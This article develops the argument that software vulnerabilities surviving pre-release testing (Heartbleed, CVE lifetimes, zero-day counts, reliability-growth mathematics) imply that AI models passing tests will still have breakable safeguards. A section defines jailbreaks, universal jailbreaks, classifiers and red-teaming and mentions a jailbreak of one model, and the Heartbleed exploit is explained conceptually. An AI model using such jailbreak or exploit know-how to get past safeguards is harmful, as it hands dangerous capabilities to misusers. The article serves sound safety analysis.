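# Software vulnerabilities found after release as a precedent for AI

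## The argument from software to AI, and the terms it needs

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that someone can exploit to break a computer system's security. Vendors (the companies and projects that publish software) test their products before release, but attackers, researchers and ordinary users still find serious vulnerabilities for years afterwards. Some people who work on AI argue from this precedent that an AI model which passes its developer's tests will turn out to have dangerous behaviours and breakable safeguards once many people use it.

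Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws the comparison briefly in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to users who try to get around its safeguards. In a footnote, it added that no software is immune to vulnerabilities either, though these are generally easier to find and fix.

### A program that trusts a length field

The argument takes its terms from computer security, and one small piece of code can illustrate nearly all of them. OpenSSL is a free library that many web servers use to encrypt their traffic. Its heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message, and the second sends the same content back. According to the security company IOActive (2014), the message consists of an 8-bit type code, a 16-bit number giving the length of the content (the payload),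 the payload itself and some padding.

Versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f of OpenSSL read the length field and copied that many bytes into the reply, without checking that the message contained that many. If a sender transmits a payload of 4 bytes with 16 bytes of padding and writes 4 in the length field, the server correctly copies 4 bytes. If the sender transmits the same message but writes 65,535, the largest number that fits in 16 bits, the server copies 65,535 bytes. The first 20 come from the message, and the other 65,515 come from adjacent memory on the server, which may include passwords or encryption keys. This mistake became famous in April 2014 as Heartbleed. A cryptographer's blog post, *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), called it "a simple missing bounds check", meaning that the program never tested whether a number was within its permitted range.

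The missing check is a **fault**, a mistake in a program whether or not it affects security. If OpenSSL had recorded the wrong time for each heartbeat, that would also have been a fault, but nobody could have used it to steal anything. A **vulnerability** is a fault that someone can exploit to break a system's security, and an **exploit** is the input or code that does so, in this case the message with the false length. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards agency NIST, traces how the fault leads to a leak. Without the check, the program accepts an inconsistent length, copies data using the wrong size, reads past the end of the message, and leaks up to 64 kilobytes of memory each time the exploit is sent. The missing check is the only programmer's mistake in this sequence, since in every later step the program does what its code specifies.

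Heartbleed was a **latent vulnerability**, present in released software but unknown to the vendor, until OpenSSL's developers learned of it. A **zero-day** is a vulnerability that someone knows of or uses before the vendor has a fix. Heartbleed became one when Neel Mehta of Google Security discovered it, or earlier if an attacker had already found it. Usage varies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies "zero-day" to previously undiscovered flaws in general.

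A **patch** is a change to the program that removes the fault. According to Langley (2014), in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, he and Bodo Moeller prepared this one. It makes the server discard a heartbeat message unless

1 + 2 + payload length + 16 ≤ number of bytes received,

where the 1 stands for the type code, the 2 for the length field and the 16 for the padding. The honest message in the example adds up to 23 bytes, and 23 bytes arrived. The dishonest one adds up to 65,554, and again only 23 arrived, so the server drops it. The patch protects only those machines whose operators install it.

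The number in NIST's title, CVE-2014-0160, identifies Heartbleed's entry in the **CVE** list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), each vulnerability that a vendor could fix independently of others should get its own entry, even if no fix exists yet. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one entry. An entry can also cover several faults. Heartbleed has one number, although NIST locates the missing heartbeat check in two source files. The number of CVEs is therefore a rough count of faults. It also leaves out much of what vendors catch early, because products that were never publicly available should not get entries.

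Two ways of searching for vulnerabilities recur in the argument. **Fuzzing** is automated testing that runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. A fuzzer testing the heartbeat code might change random bytes in valid messages, and sooner or later it would change the length field. A program that reads too much memory often keeps running normally, so testers combine fuzzing with tools that monitor memory access to catch the error. A **bug bounty** is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and it attracts people with methods that the vendor's own staff may never have tried.

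### How developers test and protect a language model

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to respond to prompts, and many current models can also operate software tools. Before release, developers measure a model's capabilities and propensities. A **dangerous capability** is something a model can do that could cause serious harm if used or misused. OpenAI judged that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that this means Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them across several well-protected systems without a human directing each step. A **propensity** is what a model tends to do in given circumstances, such as deceiving its user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports an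 automated assessment of propensities that covers deception and cooperation with misuse. Developers also arrange red-teaming, in which people or programs play the part of attackers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes automated red-teaming of Astra and repeat tests with attacks that had worked in earlier rounds.

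A **safeguard** is anything meant to stop a model giving harmful help. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to extract forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads the conversation and blocks requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Developers also monitor for patterns of misuse, and they call the combination of safeguards defence in depth, because each layer may stop what another lets through. Safeguards can be changed separately from a model's capabilities. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying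 model under two names. Anthropic offers it to everyone as Fable, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos.

A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unblock only one behaviour. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a jailbreak of this kind. A **universal jailbreak** unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Jailbreaks make existing capabilities available to the wrong people. A harmful propensity can cause trouble without an attacker if an ordinary request brings it out.

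### The argument and two stronger claims

With these terms the argument from software to AI runs as follows.

1. Software vendors searched hard for flaws before release.
2. Later search still found serious flaws in the released products.
3. The reason is that many flaws are individually rare, in the sense that few inputs reveal them, and that the search after release is larger and more varied than the search before it.
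4. Language models share these features.

*Conclusion:* passing pre-release tests is weak evidence about what users will find once a model is deployed.

The argument needs premise 1 because, if vendors had barely looked for flaws before release, the ones found later would be evidence of carelessness and would have little bearing on a developer who tests thoroughly. Premise 2 has to concern serious flaws, since even a long list of trivial ones would be little cause for concern. Premise 3 explains why flaws turn up after release, and it needs both of its halves. If the flaws were common, testing would find them, and if the search did not grow after release, most rare flaws would stay hidden. For example, a failure that occurs once in a million inputs will probably escape ten thousand tests and almost certainly appear in a hundred million uses. Premise 4 extends this explanation to AI, and someone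 could reject it while accepting everything the argument says about software.

Passing a test is "weak evidence" that a model lacks a flaw if a model with the flaw would probably pass too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a certain flaw, and a model without the flaw always passes the tests. If the flaw shows up so rarely that a model with it would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of the flaw only to about 49%. If the flaw shows up so often that a model with it would pass only 1% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 1%. The same tests can therefore provide almost no evidence about flaws that rarely show up and strong evidence about flaws that often do.

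The premises concern the flaws that remained after testing, not how many testing removed. Premises 1 and 2 would hold whether a vendor had fixed ninety of a hundred serious flaws before release or only ten. The premises therefore don't support the claim that pre-release testing is futile, which people often confuse with this conclusion. That claim would require evidence that testing removes few flaws or only unimportant ones.

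The argument also gets confused with the claim that every model will be broken with catastrophic results. That claim requires three more things to be true of each model: the remaining flaws include one that allows very serious harm, someone who intends such harm finds it before the developer responds, and no other barrier stops the attack. A person can accept that flaws remain after testing and still doubt any of these. Anthropic takes roughly that position. It expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks, but it aims to make them very difficult to produce and to detect successful attacks quickly. Whether such a plan works depends on how difficult jailbreaks are to produce and how quickly the developer responds, so the fact that flaws remain after testing does not settle it.

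### What makes an analogy strong

Premise 4 makes this an argument by analogy. In the general form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), two things are alike in certain known respects and the first has some further feature, so the second has that feature or something like it. The premises can be true and the conclusion false, so the strength of the argument depends heavily on which resemblances one picks. It is easy to list resemblances between software and language models.

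| Software | Language model |
|---|---|
| Program | Trained model with its safeguards |
| Input, such as a heartbeat message | Prompt or conversation |
| Vulnerability | Weakness in a safeguard |
| Exploit | Jailbreak |
| Fuzzing | Automated red-teaming |
| Bug bounty | Programme for reporting jailbreaks |
| Patch | Retrained classifier or further training of the model |

A long list of such similarities proves little. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. He had no account of how any of these features would produce life, so his argument gives the conclusion very little support. Galileo made a better argument from a single observation. He saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that the moon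 has mountains, since peaks on Earth catch the morning sun in the same way. His inference was good because light and shadow work the same way in both places.

The philosopher Paul Bartha has turned this contrast into two conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected, in the familiar case, to the feature one wants to infer. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. An earlier theorist, Mary Hesse, required the connection to be causal. That seems too strict, because Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and rightly predicted from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, although no causal link between those properties and the attraction was known. But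 Franklin was proposing an experiment, so his list only had to show that the experiment was worth doing. An analogy meant to tell us how much to rely on a test result needs stronger support, and a shared mechanism supports it much better than a list of shared properties.

Premise 3 of the argument about AI is the connection within software, and premise 4 is the claim that it could hold for language models. These premises give a way to sort the many differences between software and language models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed four differences in an earlier comparison of machine learning with conventional software. Patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, and often cost money or reduce performance. Many such systems may be inherently vulnerable because their vendors cannot or will not repair them. A vulnerability may exist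 in only one user's version of a model. Exploits also tend to be brittle, with high failure rates.

All four could be true without weakening premise 3. Difficulty repairing a flaw matters after someone has found it. Flaws specific to one user's version would, if anything, make the developer's tests less informative, since the developer never tested that version. The brittleness of exploits affects how much harm follows, so it counts mainly against the prediction of catastrophe.

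A difference between software and AI is critical only if it interferes with the mechanism itself. Heartbleed came from one missing comparison, and any given message either triggered the over-read or did not, so it makes sense to ask what fraction of messages would reveal the bug. A harmful answer from a language model does not come from a single missing line of code. The model's failures may not divide into separate items, each with its own frequency. If they do not, it is unclear what "individually rare" would mean for a language model, even if the two columns of the table match.

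## How long serious flaws stay hidden in widely used software

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument are the historical claims that vendors searched hard for flaws before release and that later searches still found serious ones. The most direct evidence for the second claim comes from studies of how long vulnerabilities last. A vulnerability's **lifetime** runs from the code change that introduces it to the code change that removes it. Someone discovers it between these changes, and it is no longer latent once the vendor knows about it.

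The dates when a vulnerability is first found, first exploited and first made public are easy to confuse, and they can be years apart. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used a flaw in the way Windows handles shortcut files. The flaw became public on 17 July 2010, and public databases list the first exploit as appearing the next day. But Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, traced a malicious file that exploited the flaw back to 13 February 2008. Attacks therefore began at least 29 months before disclosure, rather than a day after it. Nobody knows when the attackers discovered the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras add that it is generally impossible to tell whether attackers or the vendor found a given vulnerability first.

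The recorded disclosure date of a vulnerability can be wrong. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, compared dates in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government database built on the CVE list, with the earliest public report they could find of each vulnerability. The median gap was 27 days. In one extreme case, people discussed a flaw in FreeRDP on a public mailing list in July 2013, but its database entry didn't appear until October 2016. The date a vulnerability was introduced can also be unclear, because it may build up over several changes to the code. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that the vulnerabilities it covers had at least four contributing changes on average, and that half of them stayed unfixed for more than a year.

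### Lifetimes in open-source code

Open-source projects keep a public history of every change to their code, so researchers can work back from a fix to the change that made it necessary. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code*, did this for 11 projects, including the Linux kernel, the Firefox browser and Chromium, the code on which Google Chrome is based. They linked 5,914 CVEs to the changes that fixed them. For each fix, they looked up when programmers had last altered the lines it removed and the lines next to those it added. They then took a weighted average of those dates:

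estimated date of introduction = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ),

where each d is the date of an earlier change and each b is the number of times the search led back to that change. If three lines lead back to January 2012 and one to January 2016, the estimate is January 2013.

That estimate may be far off for any one vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the method against 1,171 CVEs for which maintainers or other researchers had already identified the code change that introduced the flaw. The estimated lifetimes were on average only 117 days too long, but the individual errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. The method is therefore useful only for averages, and they reported no averages for groups of fewer than 20 vulnerabilities.

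The vulnerabilities lasted an average of 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was 1,078 days. The average was 2.1 years for Chromium, 3.7 for Firefox, 4.7 for the Linux kernel, 7.1 for OpenSSL (the library that contained Heartbleed) and 8.7 for the network tool Tcpdump.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of vulnerabilities that last longer than t days is

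S(t) = e^(−t/1501).

Under this formula, half of the vulnerabilities are fixed within 1,041 days, half of the remainder within another 1,041, and so on. A surviving vulnerability has about a 22% chance of being fixed within the next year, however old it already is. The formula predicts that 9.6% of vulnerabilities last more than 3,520 days (about 9.6 years), and the observed share was 10%. The formula stops fitting the data beyond roughly 5,000 days, partly because much of the code is not that old.

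Li and Paxson covered many more projects, with 3,094 CVEs across 682 projects. They calculated a minimum lifetime for each vulnerability by counting from the most recent change to any line that the fix altered. If a programmer had tidied up a faulty line a week before the fix, the vulnerability would count as a week old. Even so, a third of the CVEs had lasted more than three years. The median lifetime within a typical project was 438 days, and the oldest vulnerability, an information leak in the login system Kerberos 5, had lasted over 21 years. When Alexopoulos and colleagues applied this method to their verified cases, it underestimated lifetimes by an average of 347 days, which explains part of the difference between the two studies. The mix of projects probably explains some of the rest, since most of Li and Paxson's projects had only one CVE each.

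Both studies include only vulnerabilities that someone has fixed. A flaw that a programmer introduced in 2018 can appear in a dataset that ends in 2020 only if it lasted two years or less. The flaws that are still hidden have the longest lifetimes, and leaving them out probably makes the averages too low. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed each year rose by about 43 days per year. They thought it more likely that programmers were introducing flaws at least as fast as they fixed them, while the code as a whole grew older, than that programmers were introducing fewer flaws and mostly old ones remained to be found. A drop in new flaws should have changed the shape of the distribution of lifetimes, which stayed exponential.

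Premise 2 is about serious flaws, so it matters whether the long-lived ones are trivial. Li and Paxson found that severe vulnerabilities stayed in the code about as long as mild ones. The rank correlation between a vulnerability's lifetime and its severity score in the National Vulnerability Database was −0.06. The type of mistake seemed to matter more. Buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, had a median lifetime of 781 days, compared with 230 for SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into ordinary input. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found differences between types when they pooled all their projects, but the differences were not statistically significant within Linux, Chromium or Firefox taken separately. Some projects have both longer-lived vulnerabilities and more mistakes of a particular type, which can produce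 a difference in the pooled data.

### Vulnerabilities that attackers or researchers kept secret

A four-year lifetime might be harmless if nobody knew about the vulnerability during that time. Bilge and Dumitras looked for cases in which attackers did know. They used data from the antivirus company Symantec, which had logged the programs downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008, whether or not anyone recognised them as harmful at the time. Symantec later identified some of these files as exploits for particular CVEs, so the researchers could search the log for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the vulnerability was public, they had found a zero-day attack.

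"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of records from 11 million computers, found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months by the time of disclosure, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. Some may have lasted longer, because the records began in February 2008 and would not show earlier attacks. Fifteen of the 18 vulnerabilities were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers, which helps explain how they went unnoticed for so long.

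For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, used a rarer kind of evidence, the records of a group that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits for them, many of which governments use. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. To find out how long a vulnerability stays secret after a group like this finds it, Ablon and Bogart measured the time from when BUSBY found it to when an outsider made it public. They had suitable dates for 127 exploits.

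Many of the vulnerabilities were still secret when the study ended in March 2016. If BUSBY found one of these in 2014, researchers knew only that it had stayed secret for at least two years. Leaving out such cases would make the typical vulnerability seem to become public sooner than it does, so Ablon and Bogart used Kaplan–Meier estimation, a method from medical statistics that counts each case for as long as researchers could observe it. Suppose a group holds ten exploits and one becomes public in the first year. The estimated chance of staying secret for a year is 9/10. Three of the other nine are only a year old when the study ends, so they drop out of the calculation at that point. If one of the remaining six becomes public in the second year, the estimated chance of staying secret for two years is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75%.

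By this method, the median exploit lasted 5.07 years before its vulnerability became public, and the middle half lasted between 1.51 and 9.53 years. The mean was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.39 to 8.84. The mean is less reliable than the median because many vulnerabilities were still not public when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart had to assume a mathematical form for the rest of the curve.

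The RAND times are longer than the four-year average in open-source code, even though they are measured from a flaw's discovery instead of its introduction. One reason is that the RAND figures account for vulnerabilities that are still secret. Another is that BUSBY's staff may find different flaws than public researchers do, since the two groups often use different techniques. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may be unusual, and that it measures public disclosure. The data would not show whether a hostile intelligence agency had found the same flaws and kept them secret.

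### Yearly counts of exploited zero-days

Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days exploited by attackers in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The annual total had stayed between 60 and 100 for the previous four years. Google counts a vulnerability if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was publicly available, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Bilge and Dumitras used public disclosure as the cut-off, so their figures and Google's are not directly comparable.

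Many of these zero-days were in products from companies with large security teams. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that 25 of the 90 were in Microsoft products, 11 in Google's and 8 in Apple's, together 49%. Of the 90, 47 were in end-user products and 43, or 48%, were in technology for businesses, which includes firewalls and other security appliances. *Google GTIG* (Paganini, 2026) reports that this business share was a record and that attacks on browsers fell to historic lows. Zero-days in mobile devices rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, or 17% of the total, according to the news digest Briefly, which puts the share in operating systems, on phones and computers together, at 44%.

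Part of the rise for phones may come from attackers combining flaws. Google noted that attacks on phones often chained three or more vulnerabilities to achieve one goal. If every attack used three, 15 zero-days would amount to only five attacks. If a vendor added another layer of protection, attackers might need a fourth flaw, and the count of zero-days would rise even though the phone had become harder to break into.

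A bigger problem is that the count includes only the zero-days that someone caught. Of the 18 that Bilge and Dumitras identified by searching old download records, 11 had not been recognised before. Their method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had already reported, in many cases because the attackers had varied their files to avoid detection or had attacked through websites. *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google describes its figures as what it has tracked so far and says they may change as past incidents come to light.

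A change in the published count of zero-days from one year to the next is hard to interpret, because the count includes only those that defenders catch. Suppose attackers use 200 zero-days every year. If defenders catch 40% of them one year and 50% the next, the count rises from 80 to 100 with no change in attacks or software quality. Symantec's analysts counted between 8 and 14 zero-days a year from 2008 to 2011. Google's much higher figures should not be read as sevenfold or tenfold growth in attacks, because the two organisations used different sources of data.

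### One set of faults, several CVE totals

The total number of CVEs is an even worse measure of how many flaws software contains, because it depends on how people report and group them. For example, CVE-2019-10207 covers a necessary check that was missing from several manufacturers' Bluetooth drivers (the code that operates Bluetooth hardware) in the Linux kernel. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that the fix lists five earlier changes, spread over eight years, as responsible. If each change is counted as one fault, this single CVE covers five faults, which could have produced more CVEs if people had reported them separately.

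| What happens to the five faults | CVE entries |
|---|---|
| One entry covers all of them, as in 2019 | 1 |
| Researchers report them separately, and each gets an entry | 5 |
| A fuzzer finds them, and developers fix them before the next release | 0 |
| Programmers rewrite the drivers and remove the faults without noticing | 0 |

Under the CVE Program's rules, vulnerabilities that can be fixed independently should have separate entries, so five such faults would seem to need five entries. If a project had been grouping them as one and began listing them separately, its total could rise fivefold with no change to its code.

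The two outcomes with no entry are also common. The fuzzer syzkaller, which tests the Linux kernel, had led to fixes for more than 3,000 bugs by the time Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote. Most never received a CVE, either because developers fixed them before the next release or because their importance for security was unclear. Of BUSBY's 207 exploits, 21 relied on vulnerabilities that disappeared when programmers revised the code, apparently without anyone outside identifying them. For another six, someone had discussed the flaw publicly but nobody had issued a security advisory.

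Li and Paxson refused to draw conclusions from raw counts partly because researchers choose what to look for. They may prefer severe vulnerabilities, or types that are currently in fashion, and the totals reflect those interests. Lifetimes are less affected, because doubling the number of people who report flaws does not automatically double the age of the flaws they report, though it can still change which flaws they find.

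### How well premises 1 and 2 hold up

This evidence strongly supports Premise 2. Several groups of researchers, using different methods, found vulnerabilities that had survived for years in released software, and severe ones lasted about as long as mild ones. The zero-days in Google's counts were serious enough for attackers to use. Uncertainty about the totals does little to weaken this support, since the premise requires only that later searches keep finding serious flaws, and undetected attacks would add to those totals.

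Premise 1 is harder to assess, because none of these studies measured how thoroughly vendors had tested their products before release. Some of the projects Li and Paxson studied seem unlikely to have been tested thoroughly. One, an add-on called PopUpNews, had four files and 103 lines of code. A vulnerability in it is weak evidence of what a careful vendor would miss. Microsoft, Google and Apple are better examples, but their share of exploited zero-days also depends on how many people use their products, and therefore on how much attackers gain by breaking them.

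The Linux kernel is a more useful case. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a researcher who used syzkaller to look for flaws in the kernel's USB code. He reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another after resuming the work in 2019. A different team then built USBFuzz, a tool that imitates USB devices, and found more in versions of the kernel that others had already fuzzed extensively. Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities in the verified data were in USB drivers, and each survived around 5,000 days, more than 13 years, before syzkaller found it. Serious flaws can evidently survive a lot of searching. But this search took place after release, so it supports premise 1 only if similar testing before release would have missed the same flaws.

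A vulnerability may last for years because very few inputs trigger it, or because nobody has looked at that part of the program. The argument about AI depends on the first explanation, since a developer could deal with the second by testing more widely. The USB code was searched repeatedly, so neglect is unlikely to explain the flaws that were found last. The average lifetime of four years across thousands of CVEs could result from either cause or both.

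## Why large-scale use finds rare faults that testing missed

According to premise 3, flaws survive testing because many are individually rare and the search after release is larger and more varied. The long lifetimes of vulnerabilities fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that nobody had looked in the right place. Figures on how often individual faults make a program fail are better evidence.

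In 1984, Edward Adams, a researcher at IBM, published a study of the fault records of the company's mainframe operating systems. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Faults this rare show up only when many customers run the same software and their running time adds up.

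A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of running, on average, has a 0.02% chance of appearing in a year of testing on one machine. If 10,000 customers each ran the system for a year, they would meet the fault twice on average, and there would be an 86% chance that at least one of them met it. Rare faults can also matter to a single customer if there are enough of them, since a system with 5,000 such faults would fail about once a year on every machine.

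Adams studied which faults were worth fixing before they caused trouble. He found that most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which turned up early in the software's life. After the code had been used heavily, a typical customer was better off waiting for most of the remaining faults to appear than installing fixes for all of them, partly because a fix can introduce new errors.

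### The most that surviving faults can contribute

In *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) found a limit on how often a program can be expected to fail after testing. Calculating this limit requires an estimate of how many faults the program started with, but not of how rare each one is.

Take a fault that causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour, and assume that testers fix it the first time it appears. The chance that it gets through t hours of testing unnoticed is

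e^(−λt).

If it gets through, it goes on causing failures at the rate λ. Otherwise it causes none. The fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after testing is therefore

λe^(−λt).

A frequent fault contributes little because it is very unlikely to survive, and an extremely rare one contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst rate lies in between. Differentiating with respect to λ gives (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. The worst fault is thus one that would appear, on average, once during the whole test. Its contribution is

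(1/t) × e^(−1) = 1/(et),

where e is about 2.718. No fault can be expected to add more than this, so N faults add at most

N/(et)

failures per hour.

For example, a vendor might test a program with 1,000 faults for a million hours by running 1,000 copies for about six weeks. Then 100 million people start using it for an hour a day. The table shows what a single fault would contribute, depending on how rare it is.

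| Average running time between failures | Chance that the fault survives testing | Expected failures per day among all users |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 37 |
| 10 million hours | 90% | 9 |
| 100 million hours | 99% | 1 |

If all 1,000 faults had the worst rate, about 368 of them would survive, and each would cause 100 failures a day. Users would see about 37,000 failures a day in total, though each user would wait more than seven years, on average, to see one. The total is so high because users together run the program for a million hours, the length of the entire test, every quarter of an hour.

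This is a worst case, because real faults differ widely in how rare they are and most would not have exactly the worst rate. If there were 200 faults at each of the five rates in the table, they would cause about 9,400 failures a day in total. Both figures also apply at release, before the vendor fixes anything more. If the vendor could remove each fault from every user's computer the moment it first appeared, 1,000 faults could cause at most 1,000 further failures. In practice, users keep running into a fault until the vendor writes a patch and they install it.

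Bishop and Bloomfield list the derivation's assumptions in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002). Fixing one fault must not change how often the others appear, different faults must not cause the same failures, people must use the program in the same way throughout, and testers must fix each fault after its first failure. The last assumption is easy to relax. If a fault has to cause d failures before anyone fixes it, the limit becomes Nd/(et), so a vendor that needs five failures to track down each fault could see five times as many failures after release.

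### Why longer testing helps so slowly

The limit of N/(et) is inversely proportional to testing time, so testing for ten times as long lowers it only to a tenth. Adams's records showed that the failure rate of a large system also falls roughly as k/t, where k is a constant. This is much slower than the behavior of a single fault would suggest. A fault that appears once in 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 hours of testing, but only a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

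Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explained how the failure rate of the whole system can fall so slowly when the chance of survival for each fault falls so fast. The explanation depends on how the faults' rates are spread. Say that the number of faults with rates near λ is proportional to 1/λ. Then every tenfold range of rates contains the same number of faults. For instance, there are as many that appear between once in 100 hours and once in 1,000 hours as there are between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. Adding up the contributions of all the faults after t hours gives

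∫ λ × (k/λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = k/t.

Each tenfold increase in testing removes the faults in one range of rates, and the next range has just as many faults, each about a tenth as frequent. If there are 100 faults in every range, k is about 43. The program then fails about once every 23 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, and once every 2,300 hours after 100,000 hours.

Brady and his colleagues argued that this is the best improvement one can expect from a large system under fairly general conditions. On their account, a program meant to run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing, and usually more. They found that Adams's data matched the 1/λ pattern for the rarer faults, but the number of more frequent faults fell more steeply as the rate rose.

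The law is an approximation. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a somewhat less pessimistic limit than N/(et) in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. They assumed that the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested.

Some programs improve even more slowly than the law predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this is one program analysed with one statistical model, but they had consistently seen diminishing returns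 in their other work.

### What a test without failures can prove

Developers often release a program when it passes a final round of tests without failing. If each test independently has a probability p of failing, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Testers who see no failures in n tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**.

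By this rule, 10,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability of less than 0.03%. If people use the program 100 million times a day, that would still allow up to 30,000 failures a day. Unlike N/(et), the rule needs no estimate of how many faults there are, but it does need tests that resemble real use.

Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter requirements. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, supporting this requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one computer.

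They reached a similar result by Bayesian methods, which begin with an observer's degree of belief and update it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for another t hours without failing, after running for t₀ hours without failing, is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give the program an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An even chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

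Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other kinds of evidence could make up for the limits of testing. One is a company's record with earlier products. If all ten of its earlier products succeeded, the same sort of reasoning gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one will, which is far from near-certainty. Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of a program that check each other. Experiments found that this helps much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Mathematical proofs can show that a program agrees with a formal description, but the description may not match the world in which the program will run.

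Strong prior evidence can greatly increase confidence that a program will keep running without failing. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a small safety program with a 90% chance of containing no faults and a 10% chance of containing one. The chance that it will run for 100 times as long as its test without failing is then at least 90%, compared with 1% under the formula for an observer with no prior opinion. Nearly all of the added confidence comes from the initial belief that the program probably has no faults, which would be hard to justify for an operating system or a browser.

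These results limit what testing can show, but they do not imply that every program is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for the switches' reliability came from many years of use on many machines, and a few months of testing before release could not have provided it.

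### Estimating the chance of something new

A tester who has found some flaws can make better use of the results than one who knows only whether the tests passed. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of times each flaw has appeared. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The estimate is

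probability that the next observation is of something new ≈ s/n,

where n is the number of observations so far and s is the number of things that have appeared exactly once. Here is an invented example in which 10,000 people try out a program for a month before its release and report 1,000 failures.

| Flaw | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| A | 620 |
| B | 250 |
| C | 80 |
| D | 30 |
| E | 12 |
| F | 3 |
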